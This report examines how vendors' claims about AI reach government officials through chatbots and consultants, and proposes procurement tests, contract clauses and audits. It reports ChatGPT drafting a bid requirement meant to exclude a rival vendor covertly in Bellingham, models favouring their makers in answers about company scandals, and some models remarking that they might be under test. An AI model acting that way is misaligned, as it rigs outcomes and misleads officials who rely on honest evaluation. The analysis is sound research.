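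A similar experiment on sales text would take fairly little computing, because researchers could add the documents at the end of training instead of training a new model each time. They could continue training separate copies of one model on vendors' pages about AI in government, auditors' and researchers' reports on the same products, or unrelated pages of the same length. They would then ask each copy how often a ShotSpotter alert leads police to evidence, or how many minutes a day Copilot saves, and compare the answers with what auditors and government trials have measured. They would also need to check the answers after conversation training, since officials use models that have had it.

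## Do AI models repeat sales claims to officials who ask them?

Public records show that officials ask language models for advice, so what the models have learned about AI products can matter to governments. *GovChat*, a study of how American officials use chatbots, collected 3,216 conversations from 15 state and local governments through public records requests. About 20% were about policy analysis and 16% about contracting. In the chatbots' answers, 19% of the legal citations were wrong.

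Many of the requests officials make to AI models are routine. Reporters who asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington state for two years of ChatGPT logs found staff using it to debug code, format spreadsheets and summarise meeting notes, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). But staff also used it to research business software for their city and to write the tables that officials use to score bids.

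### What officials have asked

One of those logs led to an investigation. In early 2025 an employee of Bellingham, a city of 97,000, was looking for new utility billing software. After demonstrations from five vendors, the employee told a colleague that VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference", but the purchasing manager insisted on competitive bidding. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that the employee then asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favour VertexOne over a rival, Origin SmartCity. ChatGPT suggested five, and two went word for word into the city's bidding documents. It said that VertexOne had a "well-established presence in the market", while Origin's interest in newer technology might make its long-term support uncertain.

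The employee also asked for a requirement that would exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so", and ChatGPT wrote one. VertexOne won the five-year, $2.7 million contract with a bid about $1 million higher than Origin's. At least 16 of the 350 requirements matched ChatGPT's text, though it's unclear how much they affected the result. The mayor said there was more context to the case and that the city had begun an independent investigation.

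ChatGPT's remarks about the two companies resemble a sales pitch, but the employee had asked for arguments on one side, so they don't show how it would have answered a neutral question. It supplied respectable reasons for the employee's existing choice of VertexOne, as consultants do for some hospital managers, and didn't persuade anyone to prefer the company.

When he was Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT a more open question about why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The question is one of seven in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). ChatGPT gave ten reasons, such as limited awareness, cost, a shortage of skills and resistance to change. It also mentioned that firms might doubt the financial return and that standard products might not suit them. But all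 its proposed solutions were ways to increase adoption, including grants, training, work with technology companies and campaigns "showcasing success stories", and it did not suggest finding out whether some of these firms were right to wait.

A vendor could have written the same list, but Kyle's question already assumed that slow adoption needed explaining. The record doesn't show whether he used the answer.

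Officials' chatbot use is hard to study outside the United States. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity, and it refused a request for its staff's chatbot logs, as Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025) shows. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often used chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. His ministry told the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch that he had not used them in his role as minister, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*

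### How models rate AI itself

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested whether 11 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, favour AI when they give advice. None of the models had web access.

One study began with 100 questions about investments, university subjects, careers and business ideas, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" None of the questions mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the models' lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of subjects to study and businesses to start, 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists.

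Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists, and it may well be one of the five best subjects to study, so Trabelsi and colleagues call this result "prominence" rather than bias. All their questions asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment, and they cite another team's finding that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

In the salary experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues compared the models' estimates with real pay for 2,004 jobs from US Department of Labor records. Half the jobs had AI-related titles and half did not, and the researchers matched the two groups by occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated pay for the AI jobs by 11% and for the others by 3.5%.

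The researchers then swapped the titles within 495 matched pairs and kept every other detail the same. Changing an ordinary title to an AI one raised the predicted salary by about 10%, but in the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

In the last experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and certificates American university programmes had awarded in a year. They overestimated awards from AI programmes by 28% more than awards from similar computing programmes. If a model correctly estimated 19 awards for a computing programme, it would estimate about 25 for an equally large AI programme. The gap fell to about 15% among programmes with a record for the previous year, so part of it may come from new programmes, about which the models had little information.

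All 11 models were biased in the same direction in both numerical experiments, so the bias is unlikely to be one company's mistake. But the experiments were about salaries and degrees, not how well AI products work. If the 10% effect carried over to time savings, a chatbot might tell an official that a letter-drafting tool would save 131 hours a week when it would save 119. An official who judged the tool by twenty tidy letters in a vendor's demonstration would make a much larger error.

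### Fashionable management advice

A consultant is supposed to recommend what suits a particular client. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested whether language models do this by asking seven of them, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two strategies for a company. In one case, the company could use technology to automate people's jobs or to "augment" workers, which means helping them do their jobs better. In another, it could pursue long-term or short-term growth.

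Researchers asked AI models for strategic advice in about 15,000 simulations, expecting the answers to vary with the company's situation. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the models instead tended to choose the same strategies, even when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, compares the models to a new business graduate who repeats "what's popular rather than what's right for a particular situation".

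The models' similar answers could be correct if one strategy is usually better. For example, long-term growth may be the right goal for most of the companies in the simulations. Stronger evidence of a problem would be models rejecting an unfashionable strategy in a case designed to make it clearly the best choice.

This fashionable advice sometimes conflicts with what a vendor would want officials to hear. The models preferred augmenting jobs to automating them, which suits a product sold as an assistant, such as Copilot, but not a business case like the Tony Blair Institute's, which depends on cutting posts. An official who asks such a model how to use AI may get advice that improves services without saving the Treasury money.

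Romasanta and colleagues attribute this preference to the models' training text. They argue that "augmentation" appears there mostly in favourable passages and "commoditization" mostly in unfavourable ones, and that the models' advice follows those associations. This is plausible, but they compared finished models, so they couldn't tell at which stage of training the preference appeared.

### Does marketing text cause the bias?

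The simplest explanation for models favouring AI is that companies have published a huge amount of text praising it. If so, a model should recommend the products that appear most often in its training data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) is the best test of this idea so far, although it covers everyday brands rather than AI in government.

Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to recommend one and say which they would pick. The most common answer changed in 26 categories. For running shoes, the models mostly named Nike but picked Brooks. They named Google but picked DuckDuckGo as a search engine, and named Delta but picked Singapore Airlines as an airline.

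The brands they named were market leaders, which presumably advertise more and appear on more web pages. If a model's recommendations depended only on the amount of text about each brand, Nike should have come first both times.

Parikh then looked at when the preference appears, using three open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training (pretraining, then training on example conversations, then preference optimisation). For the 26 categories where the named and picked brands differ, the table shows the probability, as a percentage, that a model chose the picked brand over the named one.

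| Model | After pretraining | After example conversations | Change during preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

The largest change came during preference optimisation, although the data for this stage contained almost no brands. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used to train the OLMo models for requests for recommendations in these categories. The better answer named the brand the models picked three times, and the worse answer once. The models could hardly have learned to prefer Brooks from so few examples.

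The same stage also changed preferences unrelated to brands. When Parikh asked OLMo 3 7B to choose a sauce, the probability that it chose pesto rose from 5% after pretraining to 67% after preference optimisation. The model seems to have learned a general preference for less obvious answers, which affected its choices of both shoes and sauces.

A model's preference for certain brands may come from other AI models. When developers train a model, they often use another one to judge which of two answers is better. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu, and preference optimisation moved Tulu's choices about 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. A company's model could therefore pass on a preference to a competitor's model without either being trained on more advertisements.

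When the question is about AI, the judges might prefer answers that sound ambitious and up to date, as "adopt AI" often does. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They also suggest that models may favor AI because their training text is enthusiastic about it, or because developers tell them that they are AI assistants. They didn't test any of these explanations.

Parikh's results don't entirely rule out marketing text as an influence. The models connected the recommended brand with advice even before preference optimisation. When Parikh gave Tulu's pretrained version the words "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. When the sentence began "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10.

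The kind of text may therefore matter more than the amount. A thousand advertisements teach a model that a brand is famous, while a hundred articles recommending a product may teach it to recommend that product when somebody asks for advice. Companies can write those articles too, and a vendor's list of the "ten best AI tools for councils" looks much more like advice than a banner advertisement does. That difference weakens the pitch of marketing firms such as Sight AI, which tells customers that being recommended starts with their "historical presence" in training data, because a long history of advertisements might only get a brand mentioned.

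*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models already favour some companies over others after pretraining, and that training them to follow instructions slightly reduces this bias. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked models more than 2,000 questions on ten topics, such as airlines and hotels. GPT and Gemini strongly favoured American brands and places, whatever type of customer seemed to be asking. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was more balanced. Training on mostly American text might well explain the preference for American brands, but Rienecker and colleagues didn't test the cause. If the pattern extends to government software, a British council that asks an American chatbot for suppliers may hear less about British ones.

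Parikh's study also has gaps. The three open models come from one laboratory, and the questions were very short. When Parikh let OLMo 3 7B answer freely instead of measuring probabilities, its choices changed in the stage after preference optimisation. The clearest conclusion is that developers can unintentionally change what a model recommends long after its training on web text ends.

### Questions about the model's own maker

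A model's advice is more suspect when its maker sells one of the options. In Parikh's study, when asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models.

Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other models did, so models don't seem to favour their makers' products in general. Developers train their assistants to know their own names, so Claude may recommend itself simply because its training brings up its own name first. Whatever the cause, if an agency deciding whether to renew its Claude licences asks Claude which assistant to buy, Claude will probably recommend itself. Parikh discloses that Claude helped to run the tests and draft the paper, so the finding depended partly on one of the models it describes.

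In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) examined whether AI models play down bad news about their makers. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Using 25 question templates, they asked 21 models, three from each company, about the stories, including whether each was accurate, how it reflected on the company and what the user should do about it. Other models scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which company's model wrote it.

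Finke and Casper measured whether a company's models discussed it more favourably than expected, given how those models discussed other companies and how other companies' models discussed it. Simply comparing scores would be misleading, because some models are more favourable about everyone and some scandals are worse than others. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means that a model is as favourable as possible about its maker and as harsh as possible about everyone else.

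| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No clear effect |

The effects are modest for Anthropic and OpenAI, and an official reading one answer would not notice them, though individual answers could be worse. Finke and Casper showed GPT-5.5 a blog post reporting that an OpenAI model had invented the grades of people applying for medical training. GPT-5.5 said that the evidence didn't support the claim and advised against taking any action specific to OpenAI. The researchers chose that example because it was unusually favourable to OpenAI, but it concerns reliability, the subject on which officials most need honest answers.

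Finke and Casper couldn't tell whether companies had trained their models to favour them, caused the favouritism by accident, or neither. A company might do so accidentally by including its own staff's writing in the training data, since that writing would tend to be kind to the company. The newest models showed the least favouritism at all four companies. This may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two of Anthropic's models wrote that the user might be testing them.

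### When a model searches the web

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. The model turns the question into search terms, reads some of the results and writes an answer from them. This lets it use audits published after its training ended, but it can also draw on material that vendors have just published.

If a third of the pages about a product came from its vendor or other sellers, a search that returned five of those pages at random would have an 87% chance of including at least one seller's page. Vendors have an advantage in real searches because they can publish a page titled "How accurate is AI for drafting benefit letters?", which matches an official's question almost exactly. An auditor's findings on the same product may be on page 60 of a report with a title about the city's technology office.

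Companies already adapt their pages to AI recommendations. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) ask whether a brand with customers on both ChatGPT and Claude can use one strategy to get recommended by both or needs a separate one for each. Parikh summarises earlier research in which search results affected small brands' chances of being recommended more than a model's training did, while well-known brands were chosen when two products had identical specifications. A small AI vendor therefore has more to gain from writing for search than a company like Microsoft does. This evidence does not show how often chatbots cite vendors when officials ask about AI.

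AI models with web access don't always search before they answer. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 web access and asked it to recommend a brand in each of 42 categories, and it answered every time without searching. An official who assumes that such an answer reflects this year's audits may be reading what the model learned in training.

Naming a source can also change how a model rates an argument. AlgorithmWatch attributed the same argument for nuclear power to two different sources and asked a model to rate its strength from 0 to 1. The model rated it 0.78 when it was attributed to a Swiss university's economics institute and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The second rating was lower because the model treated it as implausible that the foundation would argue for nuclear power.

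Many people would find an argument more convincing if it had persuaded an opponent, since it may be unusually strong. If models instead discount such arguments when judging claims about AI, they could undervalue some of the best evidence. A vendor's admission that its tool often fails is more informative than its praise for the tool, and a critic's finding that the tool works is more informative than the same finding from the vendor.

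The wording of an official's question can also affect the answer. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to help two German politicians' offices prepare for a hearing on AI regulation. Each office explained its party's worries and asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The centre-left office got the answer that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the centre-right office that it favoured caution, both with "medium confidence". AlgorithmWatch ran only small tests, and in other cases similar changes made no difference. Still, an official who writes "we are keen to adopt AI" may get an encouraging answer because of that wording rather than because of marketing.

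### How summaries change the message

Officials also give chatbots documents to summarise, such as bids, audits and consultancy reports. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports an experiment in which summaries of product reviews changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5% of cases, for example by making a negative review sound positive.

The researchers then picked examples with extreme changes and showed 70 people either the original reviews or the summaries, for products including headsets, headlamps and radios. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, which makes them about 60% more likely to say they would buy, not "32% more likely" as the university states.

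The 32-point increase is the effect of the worst summaries. If the 26.5% of summaries that changed the sentiment all had this effect and the rest had none, the average increase would be about 8 points. The true average is probably lower, because most changes were less extreme and some may have made a review sound worse. Most of the models were small, and the only commercial one, GPT-3.5, is several generations old, so current models probably summarise more faithfully.

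The San Diego researchers found that summaries tended to leave out nuances that came later in a text, which is where commercial reports often put their caveats. BCG and Salesforce, for instance, put the funding disclosure for their report on government AI after the conclusion. A summary that left out the last few pages would make a sponsored report look like neutral research, even if every sentence in the summary were accurate. The researchers tried 18 ways to reduce such problems, and none worked for every model and situation.

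### A test of advice about AI products

These studies show that models often recommend AI, overestimate some figures about it and sometimes favour their makers. None of them tests a chatbot's answers about the reliability of a government AI product against an independent measurement, and no published study is known to do so. The closest may be *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), which compares how models treat algorithms and people as sources of advice.

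A research team could start with about 30 AI products that have both a vendor's claim and an independent measurement. The list should include some claims that held up, such as ScreenPoint's claims for its breast-screening software, so that a model can't get a perfect score by rejecting every claim. The claim and the measurement must also describe the same thing. ShotSpotter's claim of 97% accuracy couldn't be paired with the finding that 9% of its alerts in Chicago had evidence of a gun crime, because both could be true.

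The researchers would ask each model to estimate the figure and calculate how far the answer leans towards the vendor:

$$\text{lean} = \frac{\text{model's estimate} - \text{measured figure}}{\text{vendor's claim} - \text{measured figure}}$$

If a vendor claims that its letter-drafting tool is 95% accurate, an auditor measures 80% and a chatbot estimates 92%, the chatbot's figure is 12 points too high and the vendor's is 15 points too high, so the lean is 12/15, or 0.8. A lean of 0 means the chatbot's estimate matched the auditor's measurement, 1 means it matched the vendor's claim, and a negative lean means it was below the auditor's measurement. When a vendor's claim is right or nearly right, the formula would divide by zero or a tiny number, so the researchers would report the chatbot's error in percentage points instead.

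They would ask every question in neutral, enthusiastic and sceptical versions, using real wording from officials' chat logs. They would also ask about ordinary software with similar claims and measurements. If the chatbots trusted those vendors just as much, the problem would be general credulity, not a bias towards AI. As with swapping job titles, only the AI label should differ, as far as possible.

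To find the source of a bias, the team could run each question without web search, with search, and with search limited to pages from auditors, governments and universities. A bias that appeared only with unrestricted search would suggest that vendors' pages were the source. If it appeared without search, the team could put the same questions to open models after each stage of training, as Parikh did. With 30 products, three wordings, three search settings, ten models and ten repeats, the main experiment would need 27,000 answers, which a university laboratory could easily collect.

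Most of the work would be reading the answers. Parikh asked for a single name, and Trabelsi and colleagues asked for lists without explanations, which makes answers easy to count but removes any warning the chatbot might have added. An official who asks about the letter-drafting tool may be told "about 92%, but test it on your own cases first". The researchers would have to score that advice as well as the number, because an official who follows it will find that the real figure is 12 points lower.

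## What reduces the influence of sales material?

Officials who can test a product themselves depend much less on the seller's account of it. Most remedies help officials run their own tests or use someone else's, and a few penalize false claims. There is very little direct evidence that any of these remedies leads to better purchases. The argument for them relies mainly on reasoning and on what went wrong without them.

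### A paid pilot with the pass marks set first

Suppose a county wants to test letter-drafting tools. It picks 500 of last year's benefit cases at random and has each vendor's tool draft the letters and mark any that may be wrong. An officer then compares the drafts with the correct answers and counts two types of error. A silent error is a wrong letter that the tool didn't mark, so it goes out to the claimant. A false alarm is a correct letter that the tool marked, so an officer checks it unnecessarily. If correcting a wrong letter takes three hours and checking one takes ten minutes, as in the earlier figures, a silent error takes as much staff time as 18 false alarms.

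The county decides that it could accept silent errors in 2% of letters and false alarms in 20%. It shouldn't use those percentages as the pass marks, because a tool that is slightly too poor could get lucky on 500 cases. The pass mark is the largest number of errors, $c$, that a tool exactly at the limit, $e$, would stay within no more than 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{500}{i}e^{i}(1-e)^{500-i}\le 0.05$$

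| Type of error | Highest acceptable rate | Pass mark on 500 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 2% | 4 or fewer |
| False alarm | 20% | 84 or fewer |

Even a tool at both limits would save time. If it also marked another 8% of letters that really were wrong, and officers caught nine in ten of those, the county's weekly work would fall from 200 hours to about 145.

However, a tool with a true silent-error rate of 1%, half the limit, would fail this test 56% of the time. With 2,000 cases and a pass mark of 29 errors, it would pass about 98% of the time. But checking 500 letters at ten minutes each already takes 83 hours, so the county has to weigh fairness to vendors against staff time.

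The county should publish the pass marks before anyone reads a bid. Otherwise a team that favours one vendor can adjust them, much as the employee in Bellingham shaped the requirements around VertexOne. The county should also score its officers' old letters in the same way. If 3% of those letters contained mistakes, a tool that makes silent errors in 2% of its letters would be an improvement.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement*, a guide from a non-profit that advises governments on buying, recommends a paid trial, criteria that officials weight before they read proposals, and payments that depend on tested results. Officials offered a free pilot should ask what the vendor usually charges.

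The main objection to testing a tool on past cases is that future cases may differ, and that the vendor will change the tool anyway. A county can deal with much of this by keeping the test, adding recent cases and rerunning it after each update. No published study appears to have compared purchases made this way with others. But the Swedish breast-screening trial shows the value of setting a standard in advance, because nobody could change it after seeing the results.

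### Current rules on testing

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a policy from the White House budget office (OMB), requires US federal agencies to test the AI systems that vendors offer "to the greatest extent practicable". This applies to contracts advertised from 30 September 2025. When agencies evaluate a system independently, they must choose the test data themselves, and the data should resemble real cases and be hidden from the vendor. Vendors must allow enough access and time for this testing. But OMB exempts common commercial software with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, so an update can still add AI that the agency has not tested.

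A contract clause from the procurement agency GSA took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers AI-enabled document tools (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run its own assessments of a language model's truthfulness and suspend its use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that makes performance materially worse. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause also overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's standard agreement. However, contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" on accuracy. The contractors' trade association, PSC (2026), had asked for a phased introduction and a lighter compliance burden.

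Rules about bids do little when only one vendor bids. In *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026), Good Law Project counted more than 280 AI contracts that UK public bodies had signed without a competitive process since Labour took office in 2024. These aren't necessarily bad purchases. A buyer can still give the 500-case test to a single vendor, but it can't compare the results with those of other vendors.

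Australian agencies have to write their requirements into each contract because, as the law firm Maddocks points out, government policies on AI don't directly bind vendors. The government has drafted model clauses, and its lawyers considered the EU's while developing them, according to AGS's *Legal update no. 327*. The EU's clauses, updated in March 2025, are voluntary. The EU's AI Act will add binding duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether people qualify for benefits. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

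### Staff who can run a test

The test needs staff who can choose the 500 cases, run it and explain a bad result to a director who was impressed by the demonstration. For *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges*, Autio, Cummings and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 American officials and discussed their findings with 25 more. They concluded that governments rarely consider performance when they buy, and recommended placing technical experts in procurement and legal teams. Google Cloud funded the work, though a vendor does not obviously benefit from better-informed buyers.

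Australia told 104 government bodies to appoint a chief AI officer by 30 June 2026, and 37 had done so by 22 May, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026). The government is also spending A$166.4 million over three years on its own AI platform and assistant. Whether the officers reduce the influence of sales material depends on their duties. An officer whose task is to spread AI could easily end up in MacKenzie's certainty trough, while one who runs tests is less likely to.

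British digital projects still rely heavily on consultants because of skills shortages, according to Computer Weekly's *Whitehall unable to reduce consultancy spend amid digital skills shortages*. The National Audit Office found that the government records what it spends on consultants but not how it uses them, so it can't easily see which work to bring in-house.

Governments can't match technology companies' pay, but they may still be able to hire analysts to test AI products, because testing a product takes far less specialised skill than building one. An analyst who spent three weeks on each purchase could cover about 15 a year. The evidence that hiring analysts helps is indirect. English hospital trusts with more planners and analysts spent less on consultants, but nobody has shown that hiring such people leads to better purchases of AI.

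### Test results from other people

If the sixteenth county could read the test results of the other fifteen, it might need only a small test of its own. Finding no silent errors in 100 local letters would rule out an error rate above 3% with 95% confidence, which would help check that the other counties' results apply there.

Contracts often decide whether counties can share test results. OMB forbids contract terms that stop a federal agency from disclosing test results internally. It also ordered a shared repository of buying advice, but only for federal executive agencies. The GovAI Coalition gives local governments shared templates and contract clauses. Polsky and Doty (2024) explain in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* that these clauses require a vendor to keep its AI FactSheet accurate. This gives legal weight to a form that vendors often treat as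 an advertisement, though a vague answer can still be accurate. Doty works for San José, the city that leads the Coalition.

Offices that lack the staff to do their own testing can use independent evaluators, but officials should ask who chose the evaluator and what data it had. ShotSpotter hired its own evaluator, and Accenture sells services based on the Anthropic models it will help evaluate. An evaluator is more credible if the buyer picks it, supplies cases the vendor hasn't seen and lets it publish whatever it finds. Vendors may reasonably fear an unfair test, so they should be able to comment on a draft, but not to block publication.

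Outside checks can correct an inflated figure, as they did for New York's chatbot, but they can change a purchase only if they come before the decision is made. Chicago had already extended its ShotSpotter contract when its inspector general reported on the system.

Public registers list the AI systems that governments use, so an official can find other agencies to ask about a system. US agencies must publish their AI uses at least once a year, along with any waivers from the safeguards for high-impact systems, according to the National Law Review. Australian agencies publish transparency statements, and a university project tracks changes to them. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to register the high-risk systems they use.

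A register that only lists AI systems doesn't show whether any of them work. It would be more useful if it also gave the error rate the office measured for each system, the date of the test, and, if the office stopped using the system, when and why. The last entry would record the abandoned chatbots that sales brochures leave out. No one seems to have measured whether registers change what officials buy.

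### Making false claims expensive

Regulators can punish false advertising, as the FTC did with Evolv, but hundreds of schools had already installed the company's scanners by then. Regulators can also do little about a forecast that AI "could" save trillions.

A quicker option is for officials to write the vendor's claim into the contract. If a vendor advertises 95% accuracy, the county can define accuracy, test it on cases the vendor has not seen and pay less if the result is 85%. A vendor that trusts its figure has little reason to refuse, though it may charge more to cover the risk. Without the clause, the county would carry that risk itself.

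Governments can also refuse to deal with dishonest suppliers. Australia's Supplier Code of Conduct lets the government exclude a firm from bidding or cancel its contract if it fails to meet ethical requirements, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). There appears to be no study of whether AI vendors advertise more carefully after any of these penalties.

### Contracts with consultants

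The Australian Department of Finance has added AI terms to its templates for hiring consultants. The client chooses whether to allow AI. If it does, the firm must describe how it will use AI, use only approved systems, check their output and keep detailed records. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that the government also plans a clause keeping consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. Separate model clauses require written approval before a supplier uses AI, but Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* warns agencies against simply copying them into contracts.

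British and American rules are looser. The UK government's *PPN 017* (2025) suggests questions that departments can put to bidders about their use of AI, and warns that AI may produce plausible but false references. The questions are optional, buyers shouldn't score the answers, and the note applies only to central government. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (May 2026), the government promised to add guidance on AI to its Consultancy Playbook by July.

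The US GSA's draft clause of March 2026 would have required contractors to identify any AI they used to do the work, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The final version does not cover AI that contractors use only internally, and OMB lets each agency decide whether to ask about it. Unless the agency asks, a consultancy could draft a federal report with a chatbot without having to disclose it.

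Disclosure alone doesn't prevent errors. Deloitte disclosed that it used AI in the report on merging Perth's universities, but the report still contained invented references. A client could also require a link and the supporting passage for every reference, then check 20 at random. If one in ten were invented, the client would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of them, and looking up all 20 would take less than two hours.

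Refund terms could give firms a reason to check their references before delivering a report. Suppose checking the references in a A$440,000 report costs A$4,000, and an invented source has a 2% chance of being discovered. If the firm expects to refund A$97,000, as Deloitte did, its expected loss is A$1,940, which is less than the cost of checking. A full refund would raise the expected loss to A$8,800, making the check worthwhile. Damage to the firm's reputation would add to both figures. Firms may object that one bad footnote shouldn't cost them the whole fee, so the contract could reserve the full refund for invented sources that support a finding.

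A firm that reviews a city's options for AI should disclose its conflicts of interest, including partnerships with AI vendors, any payments or sales targets attached to them, and whether it hopes to install the system it recommends. Disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to recommend a system the firm would profit from, so clients should also bar the adviser from bidding for the installation where they can.

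Canadian HR Reporter's *AI vendors and consultants* includes a proposal that clients should get earlier drafts and internal review records along with the final report. In the Robodebt review, these records would have shown both the client's pressure on PwC and PwC's willingness to go along with it, so some clients may not want them.

The Open Contracting Partnership wants governments to publish procurement data and documents at every stage, partly so that academics can check consultants' reports, according to Accounting Times. The Deloitte cases support this, because outsiders could find the invented references only in public reports. Australia now requires quarterly reports to its Department of Finance on new consultancy contracts of A$2 million or more, according to the department's *Reporting of consultancy contracts valued at $2 million or more*. Deloitte's A$440,000 report would have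 fallen far below that threshold.

### Checking a chatbot's advice

Officials who ask a chatbot about a product can also ask for the source of each figure, who published it and whether the publisher earns money from the sale. They then have to open the sources, since chatbots get some citations wrong.

Suppose a chatbot finds three vendor pages that give a tool's accuracy as 95% and an audit that found 80%. Averaging the four pages gives 91%. But the vendor's pages probably all rely on the same internal test, so they should count as one source. If the official gives the audit four times as much weight as the vendor, the estimate becomes

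$$\frac{95 + 4 \times 80}{5} = 83\%$$

The weight of four is a judgement, and a large, well-documented vendor test might deserve more. Officials can also give the chatbot the audits and tell it to answer only from them.

Staff at Australia's finance department must disclose their use of AI when it significantly influences a decision or when no expert has reviewed the result, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*. This rule would probably cover a chatbot's shortlist of suppliers. In the United States, no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

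Auditors could also make their findings easier for AI models to find and learn. A result on page 60 of a PDF should have its own web page, with the product's name and the question in the title, followed by the measured figure, the date and the method. A clear explanation might also score well on the quality filters developers use to select training text. Developers remove near-copies from that text, so other public bodies could describe the result in their own words and add their own tests.

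Publishing evaluations this way may not shift chatbots' answers much, because vendors can publish far more pages than auditors can. But it is cheap, and it also helps people who use ordinary search engines. Nobody has tested whether it changes what chatbots tell officials about government AI. Researchers could test this by measuring how far the answers lean towards vendors before and after the evaluations are published.

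### Small councils and slow purchases

A small council that can't afford an AI department could still run the 500-letter test. It takes 83 hours, which costs about £2,100 at £25 an hour, or £210 each if ten similar councils share it. Councils can also buy through pooled contracts, and phoning another council that uses the product costs nothing. For a cheap subscription that is easy to cancel, 59 letters without an error may be enough. None of this helps if nobody has time to organise the test, so a larger council or a national body needs to lead the group.

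The objection about delay is harder to dismiss. When the White House (2025) released OMB's new policies, Greg Barbaccia blamed the government's slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". In 2023, GCN's *Buyer beware* told state officials that there was "no rush" to train staff to buy AI, which now looks like bad advice.

In the letter-drafting example, the good version of the tool saves 119 hours a week, so a six-week test before buying would lose 714 hours of savings. The bad version wastes 15 hours a week, or 2,340 hours over a three-year contract. If the county can't leave the contract early, testing first saves time on average when the chance of getting the bad version is above about 23%. If it can cancel after 13 weeks, the bad version wastes only 195 hours, and testing first saves time only when that chance is above about 79%.

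An office that can cancel a contract easily should therefore often buy quickly and test the tool while using it. This works only if someone runs the test and has the authority to cancel. The sums also leave out the claimants who get wrong letters in the meantime, so officers should check every letter until the results are in. If a system is hard to remove, such as an agent connected to payments, the county should test it before buying. It can then reuse the test cases to speed up later purchases.
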